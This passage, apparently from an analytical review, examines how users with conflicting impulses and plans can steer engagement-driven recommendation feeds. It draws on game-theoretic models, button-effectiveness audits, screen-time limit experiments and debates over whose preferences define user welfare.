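The first thing to check is whether the feed will change soon enough for the user to care. Suppose that skipping a few videos now had no effect on the feed for 200 videos, and then raised the value of every later video by 1. For a user with a γ of 0.9, who looks about ten videos ahead, that improvement would be worth less than a millionth today, so she could treat the feed as fixed. With a γ of 0.99, it would be worth about 13, and she would have good reason to skip those videos. Real feeds begin to adapt well before the 200th video, so this calculation understates the value of steering.

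Whether the algorithm can be treated as fixed also depends on how much the user's own data affects its output, and her data affects her own feed more than other people's. A list of the week's most popular songs can be treated as fixed for any one listener, even if the service updates it every hour, because her plays barely change it, but they do change her personal recommendations on the same service.

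Finally, the answer depends on what the user believes about the algorithm, and she may be wrong. When Haupt and colleagues asked what to watch to be shown more sport, most respondents picked videos about beard-cutting or weight loss, and more than half of all respondents explained their choices in terms of gender. A user acts on her beliefs, but the actual algorithm determines what she is shown. The same algorithm may therefore count as fixed when explaining how she behaves and responsive when explaining what she is shown, or the reverse.

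| Case | For predicting what she does | For predicting what she gets |
|---|---|---|
| A five-video session on a long-used account | Fixed | Fixed, approximately |
| Several weeks of use by someone who knows that the feed adapts | Responsive | Responsive |
| Several weeks of use by someone who does not know | Fixed | Responsive |
| Cen and colleagues' music player, for someone expecting recommendations | Responsive | Fixed during the sessions, since the songs were random |
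| One user's effect on other people's feeds | Depends on whether she thinks she has any | Fixed, unless she acts with others |

Kleinberg and colleagues' model could mislead most in the third case. It could describe each session accurately even though p, q and v changed from week to week because of what the user watched. If the feed learned mainly from how long she stayed, viewing driven by System 1 would help determine the next week's content, and System 2 would adjust to each new feed without realising that it could have influenced that feed.

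## What does it take for a divided user to steer the algorithm?

A user may realise that her choices shape her feed and still struggle to steer it. If her System 1 keeps her engaged with an item for a long time, an algorithm that maximises engagement will tend to keep recommending it. Shirali works out when she can still get the recommendations her System 2 prefers, and how much of a burden this puts on her.

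The main example is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She picks a piece, and the service automatically plays others until she stops and picks again. System 2 decides whether to engage with what the service offers, and System 1 determines how many pieces play before she stops.

Another example is a chatbot whose provider charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, so her interests match the provider's, but an engineer who needs a quick answer is better off with a short one. Shirali also describes a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Over weeks of therapy, the algorithm chooses which mode is the default.

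### A game in which users move first

Shirali's general model is hard to solve, so his exact results are for a case with two items. Everyone who engages with item a, the tempting one, stays with it longer than with item b. In the music example, a is the singer and b is calm music. Some users, the workers, find b more rewarding, so what holds their attention conflicts with what they want. The others, the fans, find a more rewarding and have no such conflict. The same person can be a worker on Monday and a fan on Saturday, because a user's type describes only what she wants in one session.

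Users move first, with each type committing to a rule for how often to engage with each item. Workers always accept calm music, so they only choose how often to accept the singer. The algorithm is given both types' rules but not the user's type. It uses each type's share of the population as the initial probability that the user is of that type, updates these probabilities after every response, and plays whatever has the highest expected engagement.

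Suppose that people who accept the singer listen for 2 steps on average, and people who accept calm music listen for 1. If a worker accepts the singer with probability f, playing the singer brings 2f steps on average and playing calm music brings 1, so she has to refuse the singer more than half the time to make calm music the better choice for the algorithm. If she refused less often, the algorithm would keep playing the singer even with complete information about who she was and what she wanted, because her reward is not part of its objective.

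### Other listeners set the starting point

At the start of a session, the algorithm has to choose something to play before it knows the user's type. Shirali proves that its best policy is a linear rule. It gives each type a score h, multiplies each score by the probability that the user is of that type, and plays the singer if the total is zero or more. If L(a) and L(b) are the average listening times, a worker's score is

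h = (f × L(a) − L(b)) / (1 − γ_A × f)

where γ_A is the algorithm's own discount factor. The score measures how much engagement the algorithm gains or loses by playing the singer first.

For example, suppose γ_A is 0.5 and workers always refuse the singer. Playing the singer to a worker wastes one recommendation, which would have brought 1 step of calm music, so a worker's score is −1.

The algorithm loses 2 steps by playing calm music to a fan, however the fan reacts. If the fan refuses it, the algorithm loses the 2 steps that recommending the singer would have brought. If the fan puts up with it, the algorithm keeps playing calm music and loses 1 step each time, which comes to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 after discounting. A fan's score is therefore 2, and the algorithm starts with calm music only if workers outnumber fans by more than two to one.

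Shirali calls the acceptance rates that would get workers calm music from the start their "steerable set". If 80% of listeners are workers, the set contains every acceptance rate f from 0 to about 0.29. Workers then lose nothing by steering, because the algorithm never plays them the singer and they only need to be ready to refuse. If fewer than two-thirds of listeners are workers, the set is empty, and workers will hear the singer first even if they always refuse, because the algorithm's first guess depends on what other listeners like.

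### How far ahead does she have to look?

When the steerable set is empty, a worker has to pay for calm music by refusing the singer once. Fans never refuse the singer, so a single refusal identifies her, and the algorithm plays calm music for the rest of the session. Let r(a) and r(b) be her rewards from the two items, and γ her discount factor. Her two options are worth

Accept every time: r(a) + γr(a) + γ²r(a) + … = r(a)/(1 − γ)

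Refuse once: 0 + γr(b) + γ²r(b) + … = γr(b)/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ × r(b) is greater than r(a). In terms of her effective horizon, this means

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Suppose calm music is worth 1 to her and the singer 0.8. Then γ has to be above 0.8, so she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. By refusing, she gives up 0.8 now and gains 0.2 in each later interaction, so without discounting she would break even after four later interactions. Accepting the singer only some of the time is never better than both always accepting and always refusing.

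A worker with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, as a fan would. The algorithm can't distinguish her from a fan, and it would play the singer even if it could. She moves first in the game but ends up serving the algorithm's objective instead of her own.

Shirali measures her loss from this as "regret", the gap between her total reward and what she would have got if she were almost perfectly patient. Neither total is discounted. If a worker's horizon is above the threshold, she spends a fixed number of interactions on steering and her regret is constant, meaning it doesn't keep growing as the session gets longer. If her horizon is below the threshold, she falls another 0.2 behind with every interaction. The table shows how the threshold and the totals depend on the singer's value to her.

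| Reward from the singer | Horizon needed | Total over 100 interactions if she refuses once | Total if she always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 99 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 99 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 99 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Content that is almost as good as what she wants therefore takes the most foresight to escape. She loses little each time she gives in, but the losses add up. If the singer is worth 0.95, she loses 4 over 100 interactions by always accepting, and about 500 over 10,000.

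Making content more moreish can also make it easier for System 2 to refuse. The reward r(a) accounts for time spent staying too long, so a longer overrun lowers it. In the nightly video example, opening a cat video was worth 1 to the divided user and a science video 3, which gives a threshold of 1.5. If the moreishness of cat videos rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the average overrun would grow from one video to three. Opening a cat video would then be worth 2 − 3 = −1, so even a user who gave the future no weight would refuse.

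This works only if System 2 foresees the overrun. A user who wrongly expected to stop after one cat video would value it at 2, no matter how moreish it was, and would steer only if her horizon were above 3.

### What an extra click can do

The algorithm can infer who the worker is from a refusal, but the refusal also deprives it of engagement. Shirali next considers a platform that lets her send this signal separately, for example by clicking a small button. The click reduces her utility by c and has no direct benefit, but the algorithm can observe it.

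His Theorem 6.2 gives her best strategy when the steerable set is empty and clicking takes little enough effort. If she looks far enough ahead, she clicks when the singer plays, and accepts the singer slightly less than half the time. The click identifies her, so the algorithm plays calm music from the next interaction on. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she accepts every time and never clicks. (A corollary after the theorem appears to reverse this condition.)

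If the click costs 0.05, her average reward from the first interaction is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.35. That is 0.45 less than she would get by simply accepting, whereas refusing without a button costs her 0.8. The gain in each later interaction is still 0.2. The horizon she needs is 1 plus the immediate cost divided by the later gain:

Without the button: 1 + 0.8/0.2 = 5

With the button: 1 + 0.45/0.2 = 3.25

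A worker who looks four interactions ahead would therefore steer if she had the button but give in if she didn't.

Even if clicking the button took no effort, the threshold would fall only to 3. The worker would still have to refuse the singer about half the time, because otherwise the algorithm would keep playing the singer even after learning that she prefers calm music. The longer the singer holds her attention, the more often she has to refuse and the less the button helps.

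| Time spent on the singer, relative to calm music | Highest acceptance rate that still steers | Horizon needed with a 0.05 click |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | Just under 80% | 2.05 |
| 2 times | Just under 50% | 3.25 |
| 4 times | Just under 25% | 4.25 |
| 10 times | Just under 10% | 4.85 |
| 16 times or more | About 6% or less | 5 (the click is not worth its cost) |

Shirali concludes that a small costly signal can greatly reduce the burden on users. In this example, the button does so for mildly tempting content but hardly helps with the content that holds people longest.

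Signals that take effort often work because the effort deters impostors. Here, fans want the singer and have no reason to pretend otherwise, so the worker is best off if the click takes as little effort as possible.

### When one refusal is not enough

One refusal is enough to make the algorithm switch in this model because there are only two items, fans never refuse the singer, and the algorithm knows all of this. On a real service, fans skip songs too, and a skip might count only against that song, not against the singer or others like her. If the algorithm switched only after k refusals in a row, refusing would be worthwhile if γᵏ × r(b) were greater than r(a). With rewards of 1 and 0.8, the horizon the worker needs would rise from 5 interactions when k is 1 to about 23 when k is 5 and about 113 when k is 25.

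An algorithm that has each type's rule can also interpret a refusal. In Shirali's model, all workers follow the same rule, so if that rule were to accept the singer, the algorithm would have no basis for interpreting a single worker's refusal. Shirali considers it reasonable to assume that platforms can infer users' strategies from vast amounts of data, but this is more plausible for common tastes than for rare ones.

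The worker also has to know her own rewards, including those from music she isn't hearing. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that research on user controls tends to assume people know what adjustment to make, but that some "only know something feels off". Someone whose feed has only contained the singer may not know that she would prefer calm music, and being more patient would not help her find out.

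Tastes are fixed within a session but can change between sessions. If the algorithm starts each session with the same guess, the worker has to refuse the singer again every time. Even if she is perfectly patient, she gains from refusing only when the session has more than five interactions. An algorithm that remembered her refusal would spare her from repeating it, but it would also play calm music on Saturday, when she wants the singer. Shirali's model also leaves out the possibility that listening to the singer changes how much the worker likes the singer.

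Finally, the algorithm in the model ignores listening time, through which System 1 could contradict the refusals.

### Do real feedback buttons carry this signal?

Many platforms have a button marked "Not interested" or similar, which looks much like Shirali's costly click. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* tested YouTube's version and three other YouTube controls with data from 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension used, in the background, a YouTube control that the researchers had assigned at random. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

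| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Similar videos also came back over time. Three months after rejecting a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, one volunteer was still getting recommendations for similar videos.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, reached a very different conclusion about the same button. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the political left or right, and then repeatedly used one method of removing the topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

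Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues counted videos from a list of channels on the topic. The automated accounts did nothing in this phase except object to the topic, but Liu and colleagues note that Mozilla's volunteers may have kept watching videos similar to the ones they had rejected.

That makes it harder to isolate the button's effect, but a divided user would also behave this way, because System 2 would click the button and System 1 would keep watching. The automated accounts had no System 1, so Mozilla's lower figures may be closer to what she could expect. Neither study tested this directly.

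None of the methods Liu and colleagues tried had much effect on the recommendations YouTube shows beside a playing video. A divided user may need help most at that point, because System 1 may already be in control.

### Watching and objecting at the same time

Some evidence from TikTok is closer to Shirali's strategy of engaging with tempting content while signalling that it is unwelcome. Before their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested copies of an account that had been watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested". This last share was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

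TikTok's algorithm therefore responded more strongly to the click than Shirali's would have. These accounts watched every cooking video, so an algorithm that maximized only engagement would have kept recommending those videos if they held attention longer than the alternatives. TikTok may give weight to complaints for their own sake, or it may expect users who complain to leave if it ignores them.

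The clicks also had a more lasting effect than skipping. When accounts in the main experiment started watching the topic again, it made a significant comeback in 11 of 15 runs if they had only skipped videos, but in 5 of 15 if they had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users are unlikely to object as persistently as their automated accounts did.

### The cost of finding and using the controls

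In Shirali's model, the click is worthwhile for the worker only if it takes less effort than the reward it lets her keep, which is 0.4 in the example where the singer holds her twice as long. A single tap is probably easy enough, but she first has to know the button exists. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5 on average.

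People may also click less if they see little result. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking posts as "Not interested", the most common kind of explicit feedback. One of them did so less over time because the platform kept recommending somewhat related posts, even though it stopped recommending closely related ones. Her experience resembles the case where a single refusal is not enough.

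More control doesn't help everyone. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) tested an interface that gave people more influence over which news articles they saw. Satisfaction rose among participants who had been less satisfied with their articles but fell among those who had been more satisfied, possibly because the extra controls took too much mental effort.

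### Asking for something in words

Platforms have recently begun letting people describe what they want to see. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) reports that Facebook introduced such a control in October 2026, and that Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. A divided user will often create this conflict, for example by asking for fewer disaster videos and then watching the next one to the end.

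Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system from Meta that deals with such conflicts in two ways. It gives each item one score for how well it fits the user's stated wishes and another for predicted engagement, and ranks items by a weighted average of the two:

final score = α × fit with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a disaster video scores −0.5 for fit and 0.9 for engagement, while a local news report scores 0.5 and 0.45. The platform chooses α, the weight on fit. If it sets α to 0.3, the disaster video ranks higher, by 0.48 to 0.465, despite the user's request. If it sets α to 0.5, the news report ranks higher, by 0.475 to 0.2.

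The system also removes any item whose fit with the user's wishes falls below a set threshold, however engaging it is likely to be. This filter could help a divided user more than the click in Shirali's model does, because it removes tempting content she would otherwise have to refuse. The click changes only what the algorithm infers about her, so she still has to refuse such content about half the time. Xu and colleagues report that in tests on live traffic, their system made feeds more relevant and improved users' sentiment.

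An instruction must also last. Trattner argues that a request to pause a topic for a month should hold for the whole month, even if the user reads a related article in the meantime. Otherwise, an evening of impulsive (System 1) reading could undo a deliberate (System 2) request. TikTok says its topic controls do not remove topics entirely.

It is still unclear how well most of these controls work. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes how Cameron Moy, a doctoral student there, reviewed the five platforms most popular with American teenagers. Moy found nine common types of control, which varied widely between platforms, but "little understanding" of how they alter feeds.

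US teenagers can now opt out of Instagram's algorithm instead of steering it. Instagram introduced the option in December 2026 as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). Opting out should spare a teenager the work of signalling what she wants, but she also loses the chance to train a feed that suits her, and her System 1 can still respond to whatever appears instead.

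## Do people really watch more than they want to?

Models of users with inconsistent preferences assume that people spend longer on a feed than they would choose on reflection. Complaints about screen time are weak evidence for this, since people may only be repeating what they have heard about phones being bad for them. A better test is to let people limit their own future use and see how many do so and how much difference it makes.

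Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a test of this kind in 2020, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not hint at the study's subject. Each participant installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

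The researchers then assigned two treatments at random and independently, so some participants received both:

- The limit treatment let 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and Phone Dashboard closed the app when the time ran out. A fifth of this group could extend a limit at once, three-fifths had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes, and a fifth could not extend it at all.
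- The bonus treatment paid 25% of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. They learned about the payment three weeks before it began.

Limits were optional, but 89% of the participants who could set them chose one tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, access to limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so it was not just a novelty effect. When offered money to give up the feature for three weeks, participants on average turned down $4.20 to keep it.

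These results are good evidence that many people expect to use their phones for longer than they want to.

Participants spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, and their own estimates suggest that they spent another 4 on the same services on other devices. The switch to other apps may still have been an improvement, because people set limits on the apps they most wanted to use less. The surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched their stated ideal use, so Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

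### Separating habit from self-control

Heavy use can also come from habit, which the bonus let the researchers measure separately. While the payments lasted, participants used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a fall of 39%. Once the payments stopped, they had no financial reason to hold back, but their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues attribute this persistence to habit.

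They represent temptation as an extra benefit per hour of use that affects people's choices in the moment but not their plans. The size of this benefit can be estimated from the response to the bonus. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour changed it by about 22 minutes. Limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. Temptation therefore has the same effect as a subsidy of about $1.09 (24/22) for each hour of use. This assumes that limits remove temptation completely. If they remove only part of it, the true figure is higher.

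Habit then adds to the effect of temptation. In the model, an extra minute of daily use eventually leads to about another half minute through habit, which leads to about another quarter, and so on. The long-run effect of temptation is therefore roughly

24 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps.

The 16% is a measured effect, while the 31% depends on the model. Under the model's account of habit, limits should reduce use more over time as the old habit weakens, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments.

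The average also hides large differences between people. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, self-control problems account for more than 100 minutes of daily use for 13% of participants but less than 10 minutes for 22%. (The original paper puts the second group at 26%.)

The experiment supports the general idea that plans and behaviour conflict, but it does not test the details of Kleinberg and colleagues' model because it measured minutes per day rather than moreishness. Participants responded strongly to payment, which suggests that people have more control than the users in the model, whose System 1 ignores incentives. But participants could have earned the bonus by opening the apps less often, a decision that System 2 makes in the model.

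### What other experiments add

An earlier, smaller experiment used a softer form of commitment, encouraging people to adopt self-control tools. According to its registration, *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media* (Hoong, 2019), the experiment recorded people's actual, predicted and preferred use of their phones, Facebook and Instagram. The results, published in 2021, showed that people used social media more than they had predicted and more than they wanted.

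Comparing people's preferred, predicted and actual use helps to distinguish conflicting preferences from poor forecasting. Suppose a woman would prefer to spend 60 minutes a day on an app, predicts 75 and actually spends 90. She foresees the first 15 minutes of overuse but not the second 15. If her only problem were a poor forecast, she would predict 60 minutes.

A 2026 experiment with 149 volunteers, reported by ScienceAlert, tested a gentler measure than binding limits: goals for reducing phone use. Volunteers who chose their own goal cut their daily use by about 16 minutes, and those who received a goal from the researchers cut theirs by 11 minutes. Use in the control group rose by 2 minutes. Goals can therefore change behaviour even when nothing blocks the phone. But people with stable preferences can also meet a goal that someone sets for them, so this result is weaker evidence of inner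 conflict than demand for binding limits.

Another set of studies found no benefit from using social media less. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes an attempt to repeat a 2018 experiment in which limiting three apps to 10 minutes each a day had reduced loneliness. In the first three of the new studies, researchers randomly assigned some of 644 iPhone users under 30 to limit social media for three weeks, but their well-being did not improve.

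This is consistent with the finding that people want limits, because the researchers assigned people to use social media less whether or not they had trouble stopping. But it suggests that the harm from overuse may be small for the average person. Allcott and colleagues' results also suggest this. Their bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. They estimate the loss from temptation at about 22 cents per person per day.

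This evidence doesn't show how large the problem is on today's feeds. Allcott and colleagues collected their data in 2020, and the six apps they studied did not include TikTok. They acknowledge in a 2026 brief that short videos have become far more popular since then, which could have changed how much people overuse social media.

### What platform logs can show

Platforms hold far more data on short videos than any experiment. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, used two sets of viewing records to look for addiction. One has about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers, and the other covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They adapted the kind of model that Becker and Murphy developed, and fitted this equation to each video a person watched:

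utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a weighted total of earlier viewing in the same session. If w is positive, people get more out of a video when they have already watched others. Xu and colleagues call this addiction and found it in both datasets. They estimate that it lasts 6.7 minutes of a session in one and 4.9 minutes in the other, after which fatigue sets in. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern.

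Xu and colleagues calculate "utility" by adding the predicted probability of a click to the share of the video that the person watched. Both measure engagement. The data don't include users' plans, forecasts or later judgements, so they cannot show whether anyone watched more than they wanted to.

w can be positive even if people don't watch more than they want to. A viewer's mood may improve as she relaxes, or the app may learn what she likes that evening and show her better videos. People who are free all evening may also both watch more videos and finish more of them. Conversely, a user could regret half her sessions without w being positive, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model, a late video is no more likely to appeal to System 1 than an early one, however long she keeps watching after she wanted to stop.

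Watch time appears on both sides of the equation, because it determines both C and the share of the video watched, so part of the relationship follows from how these quantities are defined. Xu and colleagues also describe younger users as more prone to addiction, but the percentages they give for three age groups add up to 100. These percentages therefore seem to show each group's share of addicted users rather than the rate of addiction within each group.

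Even a perfect fit to the viewing records would not establish inconsistent preferences, because the addicts in Becker and Murphy's model follow their own plans. To detect regret, researchers would have to link the records to other data, such as the person's plans beforehand or their opinion of the session afterwards.

### Other reasons for regret

Regret doesn't prove that someone has inconsistent preferences either. A person with consistent preferences can reasonably choose a film and still regret it when it turns out to be dull. More persistent regret could have three other explanations.

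The first is rational addiction, in which a person has a strong habit but accepted its consequences when she formed it. Allcott and colleagues could test this because participants knew about the bonus three weeks in advance. A fully forward-looking person would start cutting down before the payments began, since a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. The model predicts that such a person would cut about 16 minutes a day early, but in the second half of the waiting period participants cut only about 2 minutes a day.

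Participants predicted that the bonus would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and that some of the reduction would last. They seem to have known about habit formation but not taken it into account when they picked up their phones. This is evidence against rational addiction, but people can neglect a habit without giving in to temptation. The demand for limits is better evidence of temptation, because a rational addict would not want limits.

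A person may also open an app for ten minutes and stay for thirty simply because she misjudges how long things take. Participants without either treatment underestimated their future use, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. They made this mistake repeatedly, even though they saw their recent use just before each prediction and were paid for accuracy. Better information would help someone whose only problem was a poor forecast. But everyone in the experiment could see their screen time in Phone Dashboard, and those who could also set limits reduced their use by more.

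Finally, people may stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Suppose a student's well-being would be 0 if an app did not exist, −1 if she and her friends all used it, and −5 if she were the only one to leave. She would need compensation worth at least 4 to leave on her own, so a standard survey would measure the app's value to her as 4, even though she would be better off by 1 if it disappeared.

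In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found a collective trap in experiments where college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram with real incentives. The platforms appeared to benefit the students when the researchers took other people's use as given, but the net benefit became negative once they included the harm to non-users. Someone in such a trap may resent every hour she spends on the app even if her impulses and her plans don't conflict.

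| Explanation | Would she pay to limit only her own use? | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided self | Yes, if she foresees the problem | She sets limits in advance, and they reduce her use |
| Rational addiction | No | She cuts down before an expected change and does not want limits |
| Mistaken forecast | No | Accurate information changes her use as much as a limit would |
| Social trap | No | She would leave if her friends did, but not alone |

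A limit on one person's phone leaves her friends on the app, so someone who was only in a social trap would not want a limit. None of the three rival explanations can therefore account for all of Allcott and colleagues' results. But several causes can operate at once, and some may reinforce each other. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues point out that one person's excessive use can make it harder for others to stay away.

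The table leaves out people with stable plans who want a limit only to avoid the effort of resisting temptation. A limit would not reduce their use much, so the 22-minute fall suggests that many participants had been failing to resist.

### Whose preferences should count?

Experiments can show that people break their plans, but they cannot by themselves show that the plans were right. Kleinberg et al. and Shirali both measure welfare by System 2's judgement, so their conclusions about harm depend on that choice.

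One argument for the choice is that people often endorse System 2's preferences both beforehand and afterward. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set limits in advance and gave up money to keep them. Later, those with limits were more likely to say that their phones made their lives better, and their use was closer to what they considered ideal. Both treatments improved the survey results two to three times as much for people who had most wanted to cut down or had reported the most signs of addiction.

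*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a philosophical argument that also supports System 2. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A person who acts on desires she endorses is, in this respect, more authentically herself than an addict who tries to stop and fails. Brown argues that recommender systems often frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour, which reveals little about what users endorse.

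However, a plan can be too strict. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) tested this by paying Americans 50 cents for each line of blurry Greek letters they transcribed in 15 minutes. In a second round, YouTube videos played before each line and appeared below it. Participants could first offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed. Even the highest offer gave only a 50% chance of removal, so Ek and Samahita could see how people coped when they had wanted the videos removed but still got them.

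About 40% of participants offered money, and most of those who faced the videos resisted them. 19% of participants offered too much and 48% too little, compared with the earnings they actually lost. When Ek and Samahita also allowed for the mental effort of resisting, the figures were 17% and 24%. Some people do plan too strictly, but in this experiment the overall losses from offering too little were nearly five times as large as those from offering too much. This comparison counts only money, so it leaves out any enjoyment people got from the videos.

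People may also plan too strictly because they misjudge how much rest they will need. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set limits that, if kept, would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. They actually cut it by 22 minutes, mainly because they extended the limits. Some of those extensions were probably lapses, but others may have been sensible corrections.

The amount of overuse is also weak evidence of whether a platform is good for people overall. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year, but these figures exclude the kind of harm that Bursztyn and colleagues measured.

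Another objection is that a person's seemingly considered view may come from someone else. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to be a painter. She may discover this only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Similarly, a user who says she should watch fewer cat videos may be repeating what other people think of them. Brown therefore treats self-understanding as a separate part of authenticity, and argues that recommendations can sometimes improve self-understanding by prompting people to question who they are.

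The economist Robert Sugden goes further and rejects the idea that each person contains a rational agent with true preferences. He would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. If he is right, System 2 is a convenient assumption, and a platform that claims to serve it may be imposing its own idea of how users should spend their time.

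The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more cautious standard. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another only if her choices between the two don't conflict across situations, ignoring choices based on a misunderstanding. This standard can't rank watching against not watching for the present-biased user who refuses an hour of video on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday. But if she prefers one clear tutorial to a padded series on both days, the tutorial is better for her.

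Supporters of System 2 can reply that it also values rest and entertainment, so an evening of cat videos can have high value and a long span. On this reading, the danger of moralising comes from how outsiders estimate what System 2 wants, for example by assuming that educational videos are always better. Users who set their own limits avoid much of this danger, because they decide how strict to be and can change their minds.

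The argument for imposing the same limit on everyone is weaker, because 42% of participants in Allcott and colleagues' study said at the start that they used their phones the right amount. Teenagers are a harder case because, as the 2026 brief notes, they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. If so, they may show little interest in limits even when their use is harming them, and a platform or parent may have no considered plan of theirs to defer to.

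## How can a platform detect the conflict, and what can it change?

A platform cannot always tell from session lengths whether its content is good for users, because swapping moreishness (p) and span (q) leaves the pattern of lengths unchanged. It therefore needs other evidence, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys, data on how many people visit at all, and users' reactions to features such as breaks and autoplay.

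### Asking users about their sessions

Suppose a platform asks some users how worthwhile their last session was, and the answers roughly measure utility. Kleinberg and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 shows how these answers should vary with session length.

The user wants the first N items of a session, and the rest are overrun. On average, a session of t items is therefore worth

v × (average N in sessions of length t) − W × t

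Each extra wanted item multiplies the probability of a session by q, and each extra unwanted item multiplies it by p. The result depends on which of the two is larger:

- If p equals q, every split between wanted and unwanted items is equally likely, so N averages (t + 1)/2. One more item adds v/2 in value and W in cost, so satisfaction rises with length only if v is above 2W.
- If p is above q, very long sessions are mostly overrun. N levels off, and beyond some length each extra item only costs the user W. If v is below 2W, satisfaction falls from the start.
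- If q is above p, the overrun levels off instead, and beyond some length each extra item adds v − W. If v is above 2W, satisfaction rises from the start.

The table shows the average utility of sessions of different lengths on three feeds, with W = 1. The first two feeds have p and q swapped, so their session lengths follow the same pattern.

| Session length | p = 0.5, q = 0.75, v = 3 | p = 0.75, q = 0.5, v = 3 | p = 0.4, q = 0.2, v = 1.8 |
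|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 items | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 items | 3.8 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 items | 6.3 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| 10 items | 14.5 | −1.5 | −6.4 |

One-item sessions are worth the same on the first two feeds, but ten-item sessions are worth far more on the first. On the second feed, satisfaction rises slightly and then falls as sessions get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform seeing this pattern could conclude that its content is both valuable and very moreish, and could help users limit their sessions. On the third feed, longer sessions are always less satisfying, though the user still gains 0.3 from an average visit.

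Long sessions are the most informative. If v were only 1.5 on the first feed, satisfaction would fall from 0.5 for one item to 0.4 for two, but reach 2.3 for ten. A platform that compared only short sessions might wrongly conclude that overrun was the main problem.

The survey's wording also matters. If people report how much they enjoyed a session without considering what else they could have done, their answers leave out W. Reported enjoyment on the second feed would then rise from 3 for one item to 8.5 for ten, and the platform would miss the problem.

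The theorem describes one user on one feed, so pooling data from different users can mislead. People who love the content tend to have longer sessions and to be happier with them. In the pooled data, reported satisfaction could therefore rise with session length even if each person was least satisfied with her longest sessions. Comparing sessions by the same person would avoid this.

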